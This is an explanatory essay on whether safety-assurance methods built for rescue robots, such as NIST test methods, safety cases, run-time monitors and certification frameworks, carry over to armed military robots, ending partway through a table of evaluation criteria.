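# Rescue Robots and Weapon Robots: Does Safety Assurance Carry Over?

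## What do rescue robots and weapon robots share?

A rescue robot is a ground, air or water machine that people use to find, reach, supply or evacuate someone in danger. A weapon robot is one designed or equipped to injure people or destroy objects, whether or not a person picks the target. The two kinds often have the same tracks, cameras, radios, navigation software and research funders. Sometimes they are the same model with a different attachment. Engineers have spent about 25 years learning how to make rescue robots reliable and how to show that they are. How much of that work also applies to weapon robots?

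The PackBot, a tracked robot small enough to carry on a soldier's back, has done both military and rescue work, though it never carried a gun in the cases below. It began as a 1998 project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. iRobot, better known for robot vacuum cleaners, made it. An immediate ancestor, Urbie, already had both military and disaster uses, according to JPL's *NASA Technology Looks Inside Japan's Nuclear Reactor* (2011). JPL, a NASA laboratory, supplied Urbie's sensors and vision software. Urbie came out of DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robots program. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, explains that the program's robots were meant to help soldiers free hostages and to help with the soldiers' own rescue searches, and sees "a clear dual use" in civilian disaster work.

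That civilian use came on 11 September 2001. Within six hours of the attack on the World Trade Center, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) was on site with robots, the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue. JPL says the PackBot searched the debris at Ground Zero. Murphy, who led one of the robot teams there and whose group archived the video, says CRASAR only drove it unofficially for a few hours through damaged buildings nearby, where mud on the stairs stopped it from climbing all the way up. The federal teams searching the rubble turned it down because it was obviously still an early prototype.

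The PackBot has a much longer record in war than in rescue. American soldiers took it to Afghanistan in July 2002 to inspect places too dangerous to enter, and more than 2,000 units went to Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly to find and disarm improvised bombs. In 2011 iRobot sent two to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where their readings indicated that radiation was still too high for repair crews. Army Technology's *iRobot 510 PackBot Multi-Mission Robot* puts total deliveries to military and civil defence forces above 5,000. Based on these numbers, the PackBot seems to be a military robot that sometimes does rescue work, rather than a rescue robot that went to war, as the popular story has it.

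The Talon, a rival robot from the Boston-area company Foster-Miller, inspected buildings around the World Trade Center, as *CRASAR's search and rescue robots assist rescue workers* (2002) reports. By August 2007, three Talons armed with machine guns were in Iraq for testing, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). The US Army and Marines had more than 5,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and only a handful were armed. Converting the Talon was fairly simple. DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* quotes an Army engineer on the "universal mounting device" that held the gun and could hold rockets instead. Ukraine's forces now use both armed and unarmed ground robots.

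### Taking the robot apart

Murphy assessed the World Trade Center robots component by component, which is also a good way to see where the overlap lies.

Rescue robots and weapon robots overlap most in the chassis and the operator station. In either role, a chassis has to climb, squeeze through gaps and survive a fall. The Solem, a 15 kg Foster-Miller robot for military and civilian bomb disposal, went into the rubble as a search robot. Searchers had only 20 minutes to search some tunnels that a crane had opened before the cranes resumed work, and the Solem was much faster than the small pipe-inspection robots that did most of the searching. The Talon used the same controls as the Solem, so the operator's skills presumably transfer too. Batteries lasted a 12-hour shift without trouble. A gun mostly adds weight and recoil to this part of the machine.

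Rescue robots and weapon robots also share sensors and radios, but differences in their surroundings start to matter here. Some of the thermal cameras at the World Trade Center were on loan from a US Army night-vision laboratory. Murphy recommends two-way audio for every rescue robot so that searchers can talk to a survivor. It has less obvious use on an armed robot, though one military PackBot kit has microphones that locate gunfire. Even with nobody interfering, the Solem lost radio contact in rubble seven minutes into its run. Its safety rope broke when the crew pulled on it, and nobody ever recovered the robot. Murphy also noted that the Solem and PackBot sent their video without encryption, and worried that a news agency might pick up pictures of a survivor. An army has to worry more about someone who jams the signal on purpose or "spoofs" the robot by feeding false information to its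 sensors.

It is harder to sort software into what the two kinds of robot share and what they don't. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) divides autonomy into the abilities to sense, decide and act. The robots at the World Trade Center were all teleoperated, meaning that a person drove them throughout, so they had almost no ability to decide. Military machines had more by 2017. Of the 336 mobile systems in Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset, 277 could handle some of their own movement, such as following a soldier or landing, but ground robots generally needed a map of the area in advance, which rescuers don't have for a collapsed building. Much of the underlying code is still shared. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) points out that the open-source Robot Operating System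 has a military version.

Person detection is the most uncomfortable overlap. A year before the attack, researchers had demonstrated software on the PackBot's predecessor that detected skin colour, heat, motion and changes in colour. Murphy describes its purpose as "victim (or intruder) detection". The camera image and the algorithm can be identical whether the people who get the alert intend to rescue the person or shoot them. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that better image processing for navigation may also improve target recognition, so a developer who works only on getting a robot around obstacles cannot assume that the result has no bearing on weapons.

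Rescue robots and weapon robots differ mainly in their payload, which is what a robot carries for its task, such as a camera, a gas detector, a stretcher or a machine gun. The payload is usually added last. This fits a broader pattern, as civilian and military products generally diverge late in development, when they have to meet different performance criteria.

### Armed, autonomous and dual-use

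Some military robots, such as the PackBot used in Afghanistan, are not weapon robots. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 381 military systems with some autonomous function, of which 195 were unarmed, 175 were armed and 11 had unclear status.

Not every weapon robot is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The armed Talon does not qualify because a soldier aimed and fired it by remote control. An example that does is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air, finds a radar and attacks it. Definitions differ, however. The American one depends on whether a human has to intervene after activation, and the Red Cross's on whether the machine itself performs the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Britain's 2017 definition requires the machine to be able to understand higher-level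 intent, and it is doubtful that the Harpy would meet it.

"Dual use" has two meanings, and people switch between them when they argue about robots. In arms control and export control, it describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin adopt a broader sense from the philosopher John Forge, in which a thing is dual-use if its intended purpose is good, or at least not bad, and it also has a potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend. A surgical robot that a criminal could use to harm a patient is dual-use in the broad sense even if it has no military use. The Tactical Mobile Robots clearly fit the narrow sense but are an awkward fit for the broad one, because their sponsor had both military and civilian uses in mind from the start, which makes it hard to call either one misuse.

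### What assurance means

Assurance combines several kinds of work to produce justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Before sending a robot into a void, for example, a fire chief needs good reasons to believe that it will get the pictures and will not make things worse for anyone inside.

Verification checks that a system matches its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its purpose. Suppose a specification allows a robot five minutes to start up, and the finished robot takes four. It passes verification. But rescuers at the World Trade Center walked away from robots that were not ready, and CRASAR learned to keep its robots powered up so that a picture arrived in under two minutes. A robot that took four minutes would have been useless to those rescuers, so it would fail validation.

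Boulanin and Verbruggen describe two ways to check a system. A formal proof shows mathematically that the system will behave correctly in every case the model covers, but someone first has to translate the system's properties into mathematics, which gets very expensive as the system grows. Testing is more direct but gives weaker results, because engineers try a sample of situations and infer the rest. Autonomy makes both methods harder, because a robot that can respond to more things in more ways has more possible states than anyone can check, and one that keeps learning in the field needs a new evaluation each time it learns something.

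Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. A testing body might certify that a robot's motors will not ignite gas in a damaged building, but that certificate would not cover the robot's ability to climb stairs. Armed forces sometimes deploy systems before certification is complete. The US Air Force deployed its Predator drone even though the aircraft had failed its operational tests.

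A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For example, a very small safety case could use Murphy's figures for the pipe-inspection robots that CRASAR sent into the rubble. The claim is that the robot will not injure a trapped person by driving into them. The argument is that it is too light and too slow to do so. The evidence is that it weighs 4.5 kg and has a top speed of under 8 centimetres per second. A real safety case would also cover falling debris, gas, snagged tethers and other hazards, with a claim, an argument and evidence for each. Anyone who disagreed could point to the step they rejected.

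### The symmetry claim

None of these definitions mentions rescue, so a method that makes a rescue robot dependable may also make a weapon robot dependable, even though people build one to prevent harm and the other to cause it. We can call this the symmetry claim.

A robot is "dependable" here if it does what its users specified and nothing else. Injuring anyone is a failure for a rescue robot, but a weapon robot is meant to injure its chosen target and fails if it injures anyone else. A more dependable weapon robot therefore hits its intended target more often and hits anything else less often. Calling it "safer" without saying for whom hides this difference from a rescue robot.

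The claim has decent support. Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that autonomy is hard to test in all systems, armed or not, and they recommend that governments discussing autonomous weapons learn from the civilian aerospace, car and robotics industries. They also cite the US Air Force's chief scientist, who wrote in a 2010 report that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking. If that diagnosis was right, a civilian researcher who works out how to test an autonomous rescue robot also eases one of the constraints on autonomous weapons. Law, cost and soldiers' distrust of the technology also hold these weapons back.

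Still, the claim runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

A method developed for one kind of robot may not work technically on the other. The PackBot's predecessor had software that let it detect when it had flipped over and right itself. This would have been very useful in New York, but the PackBot was not compatible with the older machine, so nobody could readily transfer the software, even though the same company had built both robots. General methods such as fault detection or formal proof are easier to transfer than specific code, but they still depend on assumptions. A common assumption in rescue work is that nobody is trying to defeat the robot.

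Evidence that is valid for one use of a robot may not be valid for another. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions behind the reasoning, and the faults and threats that the engineers considered. Evidence can stop applying even when no weapon is involved. Fire crews like thermal cameras because a warm body stands out even under dust, but inside the World Trade Center rubble everything was hot, and the cameras were no help. The method for testing the cameras was still sound, but results from an ordinary house fire no longer applied. Arming a robot and sending it against an enemy changes far more of the context at once. Some evidence will still apply, since a battery that lasts a 12-hour search shift will probably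 last about as long on guard duty if the load is similar.

The remaining question is whether the reuse is desirable, and the battery is a good test case because the technical side is so straightforward. Even if the endurance test works on an armed sentry robot and the old results hold, people can still disagree about whether it is good to have made a 12-hour armed sentry easier to field, and more battery data will not settle that. One person may welcome the result because a sentry that does not fail halfway through its shift is less likely to endanger the people around it. Another may object that unreliability was one of the few things keeping such machines out of service.

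## Do performance tests written for rescue robots work for military robots?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed dozens of tests, including one for battery endurance, for what it calls response robots, the machines that search teams, fire crews, bomb squads and soldiers send into dangerous places first. Rescuers supplied the first requirements. Military agencies then helped pay for the work and bought robots based on the results. The tests suit military robots that carry cameras and grippers, but a buyer learns much less from them about a robot with a gun.

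### From rubble to a standards committee

NIST began with mock-ups of collapsed buildings, where robots had competed since 2000, first at contests of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and from 2001 in the RoboCup Rescue league, according to *Evolution of a Performance Metric for Urban Search and Rescue Robots* (Jacoff, Weiss and Messina, 2003). The Department of Homeland Security started a project with NIST in fiscal year 2004 to develop formal standards. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) describes the three workshops that followed, with members of 20 federal rescue task forces and the National Guard. The rescuers wanted robots mainly for reconnaissance and the first search for victims, and pictured them entering through a 2-inch bore hole, a 24-inch triangular gap or a doorway. The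 work already had a military connection, since some of the 13 robot categories under discussion came from DARPA programmes.

In December 2005 a task group at ASTM International (2005), which publishes voluntary technical standards, drafted a scope that covered only "robot systems used in urban search and rescue applications". The focus soon widened, and *Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Jacoff and Messina, 2007) discusses related standards for bomb-disposal robots. The committee behind the tests, now called E54.09, represents robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators equally, and some of the administrators are military.

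RoboCup Rescue remained the place to try out new tests, because a contest supplies many different robots in a few days. At the 2017 event in Nagoya, teams ran almost 500 trials in four days by refereeing one another, according to NIST's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan* (2017). However, NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) reports that its engineers gave up on one design of raised ramps because it was too hard to build and did not challenge robots as intended.

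The Department of Homeland Security has paid for most of this work. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* also credits the Department of Justice, the Army Research Laboratory, DARPA, and JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation. NIST developed the tasks for DARPA's disaster-robot contest. According to NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, the project had developed more than 50 tests for ground, air and water robots by September 2025, and ASTM had standardised more than 20 of them. Manufacturers, emergency responders and soldiers were still trying out the rest.

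### Ramps, laps and holes

The ramp test uses a lane of wooden ramps, each sloping at 15 degrees, that form a field of small peaks and valleys. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (2020) sets out the procedure:

1. The tester picks a clearance width to match the places where the robot will work, typically 30, 60, 120 or 240 cm. Everything else scales with it, so the lane is twice as wide as the clearance and at least six times as long.
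2. The operator sits where they can neither see nor hear the robot, and drives it by camera around two barriers, either in a figure of eight or forwards and then back in reverse.
3. Each circuit without a fault counts as one success. It is a fault if the robot damages the lane, leaves it or gets any outside help, including a tug on its safety rope.
4. After 10 to 30 circuits, which should take 10 to 30 minutes, the tester reports how many succeeded, what share that was of all attempts, and how fast the robot went.

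The speed test is simpler. Two obstacles stand at either end of a 24-metre line, and the robot has to drive along the line with its wheels or tracks straddling it, loop round the far obstacle and come back. NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) gives one point for each clean lap within a time limit, such as 10 or 20 minutes, and nothing for a lap in which the robot strays off the line. The operator can also have the robot pick up a weight and carry it throughout, and the tester then multiplies the weight by the distance covered.

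A third test measures the arm. The robot stands on uneven ground, grips a drill bit, and touches it to or pushes it into nine oversized holes in a three-by-three grid. NIST's *Dexterity, Strength, and C-IED/EOD Tests* (2021) also includes bomb-squad tasks such as cutting straps and breaking car windows. Another of these tasks, placing a disruptor (a device that breaks up a bomb before it can go off), is the closest the tests come to handling a weapon.

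### Why soldiers could use them

NIST and ASTM standardize the tests but not the robots. They fix the ramps, the driving route and the scoring, and each buyer decides what score is good enough. A rescue team that works in flattened houses might insist on the narrowest lane, while an army that wants to search roadside culverts could independently pick different tests from the same list. A robot tested in Japan can go on the same chart as one tested in Maryland because each test is run the same way in both places.

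The military has used these tests to help buy robots. Messina, Huang and colleagues report in *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* that JIEDDO picked 27 tests to specify a very light reconnaissance robot, then bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. For a purchase of the same class of robot, NIST devised a new test in which people threw the robot over a 2.4-metre wall. After each landing, it had to drive to a circle, read a hazard label and pick up spoken numbers. Developers were reluctant to throw their robots at first, and some later redesigned the wheels. The German armed forces opened a site for some of the tests at Koblenz in 2012.

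Soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams had used the tests to specify robots worth more than $60 million in total, according to Jacoff, Virts and Saidi. NATO bomb-disposal teams have also adopted some of the methods, according to a profile of the NIST team by the Service to America Medals, an award for US federal employees. One team leader wrote to NIST that its work "has saved my life on numerous occasions". An award profile is bound to be flattering, and this one doesn't specify which methods NATO adopted. Still, the purchases and the German test site leave little doubt that militaries use the tests.

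But these buyers wanted robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Their experience shows that rescue tests work for military robots, although weapon robots are a narrower and harder case.

### How much does a pass prove?

NIST's threshold for a pass is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Reliability is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run. The 80% confidence level means that a robot whose true reliability is only 80% would pass by luck at most one time in five.

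A robot passes if it completes 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has a 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, chance of ten successes in a row, and a worse robot has a lower chance. Ten out of ten therefore supports a reliability of at least 80% with 89% confidence. By the same method, one fault in 20 gives 93% confidence and three in 30 gives 88%.

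The official figure is lower because a robot that makes a mistake in its first ten attempts can continue to 20, and then to 30. With three chances, our 80% robot passes about 19.5% of the time, so the confidence is just over 80%. NIST's arithmetic is therefore correct, at least for a single trial.

A pass is weaker evidence when developers can retry the test. Messina and colleagues' guide lets them repeat it as often as they need and withhold the failures, although each repeat must run to the full 30 repetitions. With five tries, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 52% chance of passing at least once. A 70% robot has only about a 7% chance, so the loophole mostly helps borderline machines. The rule is meant to encourage developers to attempt hard tests, which is reasonable, and buyers can protect themselves by repeating the tests on delivery. Still, letting sellers withhold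 failed tests would be bad for weapon buyers.

The larger problem is the 80%. A reconnaissance robot that gets stuck on one run in five is a nuisance. If the "fault" were shooting the wrong person, nobody would accept anything close to that rate. The number of trials needed, all of them without a failure, is the logarithm of (1 − confidence) divided by the logarithm of the reliability, rounded up. At 95% confidence this gives:

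| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

At roughly one circuit a minute, a determined manufacturer could complete 2,995 circuits of the ramp lane in about 50 hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 circuits. Either way, the testing would cover only one robot in one lane at one setting, and it would still allow for one failure in a thousand circuits.

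The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one trial does not affect the next. This is nearly true of tests on wooden ramps but not of combat, because an enemy who notices that a robot struggles with smoke will use more of it.

### What the scores leave out

No score in these tests measures harm to bystanders, and there are no bystanders in the test lane. Some draft tests cover what a robot does when it loses power or radio contact, and ASTM's ramp standard has rules on emergency stops to protect the test staff. These tests and rules are also useful for an armed robot, but they don't show where a missed shot would go. The ramp standard includes a disclaimer that it does not cover every safety concern.

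The tests don't cover the choice of target either, although they do include searching. In one test, an operator drives a robot through a maze to find 20 targets, such as hazard labels. In NIST's 2011 charts, which cover 16 robots, operators found between 65% and 100% of the targets but correctly identified as few as 26% of the ones they found. Neither score counts how often operators chose something they should have left alone, which would be the most important number for a weapon.

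The tests also have no adversary. The radio tests measure range with and without obstructions, and NIST's 2022 list of 39 ground tests includes none for jamming, false signals or gunfire. The operators are experts chosen by the developer, and they work in a quiet room. A frightened soldier will presumably do worse, and the guide suggests that other operators compare their scores with the expert's.

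Adding a gun to a robot would at least trigger new tests. Under the guide's rules, a robot with a changed configuration should repeat the whole set, because a new part can weaken an existing ability, as when an added arm makes a robot worse at climbing stairs. But under the ramp standard, testers may typically disregard subtler changes, including changes to software. That shortcut is sensible for a robot that a person drives, but it would be a serious gap for an autonomous weapon, because a software update could change what the weapon attacks.

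A robot's test scores depend little on what the robot is for, as a case in Dallas shows. In July 2016, Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016) reported that ASTM was doubling its set of 15 tests for response robots. That same month, Dallas police used a robot to kill a sniper. An arm test can help predict whether a robot will put an object in the right place, and the result is the same whether the object is meant to disable a bomb or to kill someone.

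### A more realistic trial

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) is less repeatable than NIST's tests but more realistic. Teams take their robots through complete missions in woods and over rough ground, and a panel of judges assesses them.

ELROB once had separate military and civilian editions. *European land robotic trial 2008 (elrob)* lists military trials at Hammelburg, Germany, in 2006 and 2008, and a civilian one at Monte Ceneri, Switzerland, in 2007. The civilian edition seems to have ended. ELROB's announcement for 2018 called that year's event the tenth trial and the seventh military one, so at most three had been civilian. The research institute Fraunhofer FKIE says in *Field trials for the elite of European military robotics* that it now runs the trial every two years on behalf of the German armed forces.

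The military event still included rescue as one of its tasks. In June 2026, 21 teams went to the Thun training area in Switzerland for five scenarios: driving in convoy, carrying supplies, reconnaissance, dealing with unexploded munitions, and finding and evacuating casualties. At the opening, a Swiss brigadier listed medical evacuation and enabling the use of standoff weapons among the jobs robots could do for soldiers (Kolb, *ELROB 2026*, 2026). None of the scenarios involved using a weapon against people. Even without such a task, no system met all the requirements, and many robots had serious trouble with narrow passages and moving obstacles (Fraunhofer FKIE, *ELROB 2026*, 2026).

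## Does a rescue robot's safety case hold once it carries a weapon?

Casualty evacuation, one of the ELROB scenarios, is a good subject for a safety case because a wounded person on a moving robot can be harmed in many ways. In a hypothetical example, a tracked robot carries a stretcher on its back. An operator drives it to the casualty by camera. It then drives itself back along the same route at up to 1 metre per second, while the operator watches and can take over.

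The claim is that the robot will bring a casualty to the medics without making their injuries worse or injuring anyone else. Each line of the safety case below lists a hazard, some evidence, and an assumption that must hold for the evidence to count. The last column shows what happens to that line if an army replaces the stretcher with a gun that the operator aims and fires remotely. The robot and its test results are invented.

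| Hazard | Evidence | Assumption | With a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot runs into someone | It stopped within 0.75 m in all 299 tests | Its sensors and brakes work as well as they did in the tests | Holds, if the robot's weight is similar |
| The battery dies on the way | It passed an endurance test | The load and temperature are similar | Holds, if the robot's weight is similar |
| The robot tips over | It drove 30 clean circuits of the ramps with a dummy on the stretcher | The load is as heavy and as high as the dummy | Needs new tests, because a gun has recoil |
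| The radio link drops | It stopped and waited every time | Someone friendly will reach it first | Fails |
| The operator misjudges the scene | Trained operators completed practice evacuations | Everyone on the screen is someone to help or avoid | Fails |
| An outsider takes control | The link has a password | Nobody skilled is trying | Fails |

Of the six parts of the rescue robot's safety case, two still hold once it carries a weapon, one needs new tests and three fail. Some of the problems come from the battlefield rather than the gun, since an enemy might also hijack or capture an unarmed stretcher robot. The part about the operator fails because of the gun, since practice at finding and collecting casualties is no evidence that someone can decide whom to shoot.

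The bigger problem is the claim itself, since an armed robot is meant to injure people. The army needs a new claim, perhaps that the robot will injure only lawful targets chosen by the operator. The evidence for that claim must address new hazards. The gun might go off by accident, a shot might miss and hit someone behind the target, or the operator might mistake a farmer for a fighter. The rescue case contains no evidence on any of these. The lines of the rescue case that still hold save the army some testing, but they support a safety case only for the vehicle.

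### When does harm count as a mishap?

Armed forces have their own safety engineering for weapons, and most of it is about accidents. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an American standard that engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional" death, injury, illness or damage. A hazard is a condition that could lead to one. The standard applies to any US defence system, so the stretcher robot and the armed robot would both go through the same process:

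1. Engineers list the hazards and rate how bad each mishap could be. The scale runs from negligible, which costs nobody a day's work, to catastrophic, which includes any death.
2. They rate how likely it is, from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.
3. A table turns the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.
4. They reduce the risk, preferably by designing the hazard out. If they can't, they try a less dangerous design, then safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, training and protective gear. They should avoid relying on that last group alone where a mishap could kill.
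5. An authorised official accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A representative of the users also has to agree if the risk is serious or high.

Suppose it is unlikely but possible that the stretcher robot will run over and kill someone during its lifetime. That risk is rated serious. A reliable speed limiter might make the accident improbable, which would lower the rating to medium. The rating can't go any lower while a death remains possible, however unlikely. The risk of a gun going off in a storeroom is assessed the same way, so this part of safety engineering works well for weapons.

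The table doesn't cover a shot that kills an enemy soldier as the operator intended, because that isn't a mishap. The laws of war and the operator's orders, not the standard, determine whether the shot was justified. The farmer's death is harder to classify because the operator meant to hit that person but did not mean to kill a civilian. The 2012 definitions don't settle whether such a death is "unintentional".

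The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to cover civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that a wider plan to protect civilians called for the change, so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features such as a way to abort after launch. The amendment defines civilian harm and includes measures against it among the example requirements that a weapons programme should identify. This is modest progress, because Hales's list of changes includes no new definition of a mishap and no new way to score the risk of shooting the wrong person.

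The gap matters for autonomous weapons because, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons relies on MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The same two officials report in *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new version would follow if the Pentagon approved one. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to the existing version in safety rules dated 1 May 2026.

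In Britain, a safety case covers both the equipment and the person operating it. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, give the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design and maintenance show that the gun is "safe to operate", and the soldier's training shows that they can "operate safely", which includes judging when to pull the trigger. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare these two parts to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence.

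Senior people called duty holders can approve departures from normal safety rules for military gain, and the more lives are at risk, the more senior the duty holder must be. The Ministry of Defence (2026) describes duty holding as a way to match accountability for a risk with the authority and resources to manage it. The decision to harm someone falls under the half of the safety case that covers the soldier. An intended killing is not a safety failure, but others can at least examine the judgement of the trained person who made the decision.

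That stops working when software makes the decision, because there is no soldier to train and equipment certificates were never meant to cover judgement. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third finding, "safe to operate itself safely". Assessors would check the training data, the surroundings, the other machines nearby and the effect on local communities, as well as the hardware and software. The weapon would get interim approval, then full approval after a long record of good performance. The authorities could withdraw full approval at any time.

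The proposal was still hypothetical in 2024, when Spayne and colleagues were checking it in interviews. They had already interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, most of whom confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The researchers expect that some systems will never qualify, and they don't think it is viable yet to buy systems that are autonomous as a rule rather than an exception.

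It is reasonable to require a long track record from a stretcher robot, which can carry dummies around a training ground for months, but much harder to require one from an autonomous weapon. Simulations and exercises can supply part of the weapon's record, but the most important part is real decisions to shoot people, and some of the errors would cause deaths.

### Why speed limits transfer and rules about people don't

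A run-time monitor is a program that checks a robot while it works by comparing a measurement with a limit many times a second. If the robot crosses the limit, or is about to, the monitor overrides the main software and starts a fallback such as braking. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor will detect the problem in time and that the fallback is safe, which is usually much less work than proving that the main software is right in every situation.

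The stretcher robot's speed limit, for example, depends on its stopping distance. This is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes and *a* is its deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 3.75 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. If smoke prevents its sensors from detecting a person more than 1 metre away, the monitor has to limit its speed to about 1.2 metres per second.

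The formula does not depend on the robot's purpose. A gun may change the robot's weight and therefore its braking, but engineers can measure the braking again and enter the new value. The robot can also measure its own speed without any information about the people around it.

A limit on where the robot can go transfers nearly as well. The monitor compares the robot's position with a boundary on a map and stops the robot at the edge. An enemy might feed the monitor a false position, so an army would need a more robust way to locate the robot. The robot could also fire across the boundary, so the army would have to restrict where the gun can point and allow for how far a shot travels.

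The rule "do not shoot civilians" is just as easy to write down, but no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. A monitor could use the robot's own camera and recognition software, but it would then share many of their mistakes, and errors in identifying people are a serious problem even in rescue work. A person's status can also change in a second, as when a fighter surrenders and becomes a protected person while wearing the same clothes and standing in the same place.

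A robot must respond safely to a problem as well as detect it. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, but engineers have to choose whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in easier conditions, and verify that fallback too. The stretcher robot may have no good fallback, since stopping could kill a casualty who needs surgery.

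A gun has the simpler fallback, which is not to fire. This is easy to define and test, though it can put soldiers at risk if they are relying on the gun for protection. The difficulty is knowing when to use the gun.

Leahy and colleagues also want autonomous systems to detect when a change in their surroundings has undermined their earlier verification, and to alert their users. Arming a robot is an easier change to catch, because the people who arm it know about the change and can redo the analysis first.

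### Certifying a robot layer by layer

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides an autonomous system into three layers and discusses how regulators might certify each one. The framework covers autonomous systems in general, but it helps to show where a rescue robot's safety evidence stops being useful once the robot carries a weapon.

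The bottom layer, reactions, is the fast, low-level control that keeps a robot upright, follows a path and brakes for obstacles. Engineers can test this layer heavily and analyse much of it mathematically. Most of the stretcher robot's safety evidence for this layer carries over, but the weapon's weight and recoil require new tests.

The middle layer consists of explicit rules about required behaviour. The stretcher robot might have rules to stay on its route and to stop when someone blocks it. Formal proof suits this layer because engineers can check whether the software ever chooses an action that a rule forbids. The same method could show that an armed robot never fires at anyone its software has labelled a casualty, but it could not show whether the label was correct.

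The top layer is principles, the more general aims that guide a system when no rule fits or when rules conflict. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. For the stretcher robot, a principle might be to keep the casualty alive, even if this means leaving the planned route. A weapon robot must weigh a military aim against the lives of people nearby, and no evidence about the stretcher robot shows how well it would do that. Fisher and colleagues don't define a good decision, so their framework provides no way to judge this either.

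Certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored has a different fault from one that speeds to avoid an accident. Investigators of a wrongful shooting by an armed robot would want to make the same distinction.

Existing certificates don't extend a rescue robot's safety case to an armed robot. One standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers personal care robots, including some that carry people. However, ISO's robotics committee excludes military applications, and most of the standards that Fisher and colleagues surveyed barely cover autonomy.

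### The Zurich schema

*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) applies one evaluation procedure to both rescue robots and weapon robots. The Swiss defence ministry's technology centre funded the work to help officials decide which robots to buy. The team, led from the University of Zurich, drew on 21 expert interviews and a two-day workshop.

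The procedure has three steps. Evaluators first check that the machine is a robot with some autonomy. They then rate its energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with its surroundings, learning and mobility as low, medium or high. A robot falls under the schema if any rating is high, but not if all five are low. The stretcher robot qualifies because it can cross varied ground.

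Evaluators next assess intent by asking whether the robot has a weapon such as a gun or explosives, something that damages people's senses or nervous system, a design meant to terrify, or any other destructive device. If all four answers are no, they use only the 29 criteria in set A. Otherwise they add the eight in set B.

The answer to the weapon question is also yes if the design lets someone add a weapon "effortlessly". A stretcher robot with a general-purpose mounting plate might therefore face set B before anyone has armed it. Rescuers like robots that can swap a stretcher for a camera or a water tank, but under this rule that convenience counts against the robot. The rule seems right, given how easily an army armed the Talon.

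In the last step, evaluators rate each criterion green, amber or red, or grey if it doesn't apply, and give it a low, medium or high weight. No number of reds rules a robot out, but the more ambers and reds it has, the stronger the justification the buyer needs. The schema doesn't replace the legal weapons review that states carry out.

Set A has two criteria about the robot's body, eleven about its behaviour, seven about its operator, four about where it works and five about other matters. The table applies them, in that order, to the example. "Same" means the stretcher robot's rating should stand after the swap, "recheck" means evaluators need new evidence, and "worse" means the rating will probably fall.

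| Set A criterion | What evaluators ask | With a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Does its look cause only suitable reactions? | Recheck |
| Physical safeguards | Can its moving parts hurt people? | Recheck |
| Autarchy | Can people cut its power or intervene? | Same |
| Behaviour recorder | Would its records explain an accident? | Recheck |
| Deception | If it plays on emotions, is any deception justified? | Same |
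| Dilemma behaviour | Does it cope when every option harms someone? | Worse |
| Safety feature testing | Do critical safety features work, and can users retest them? | Recheck |
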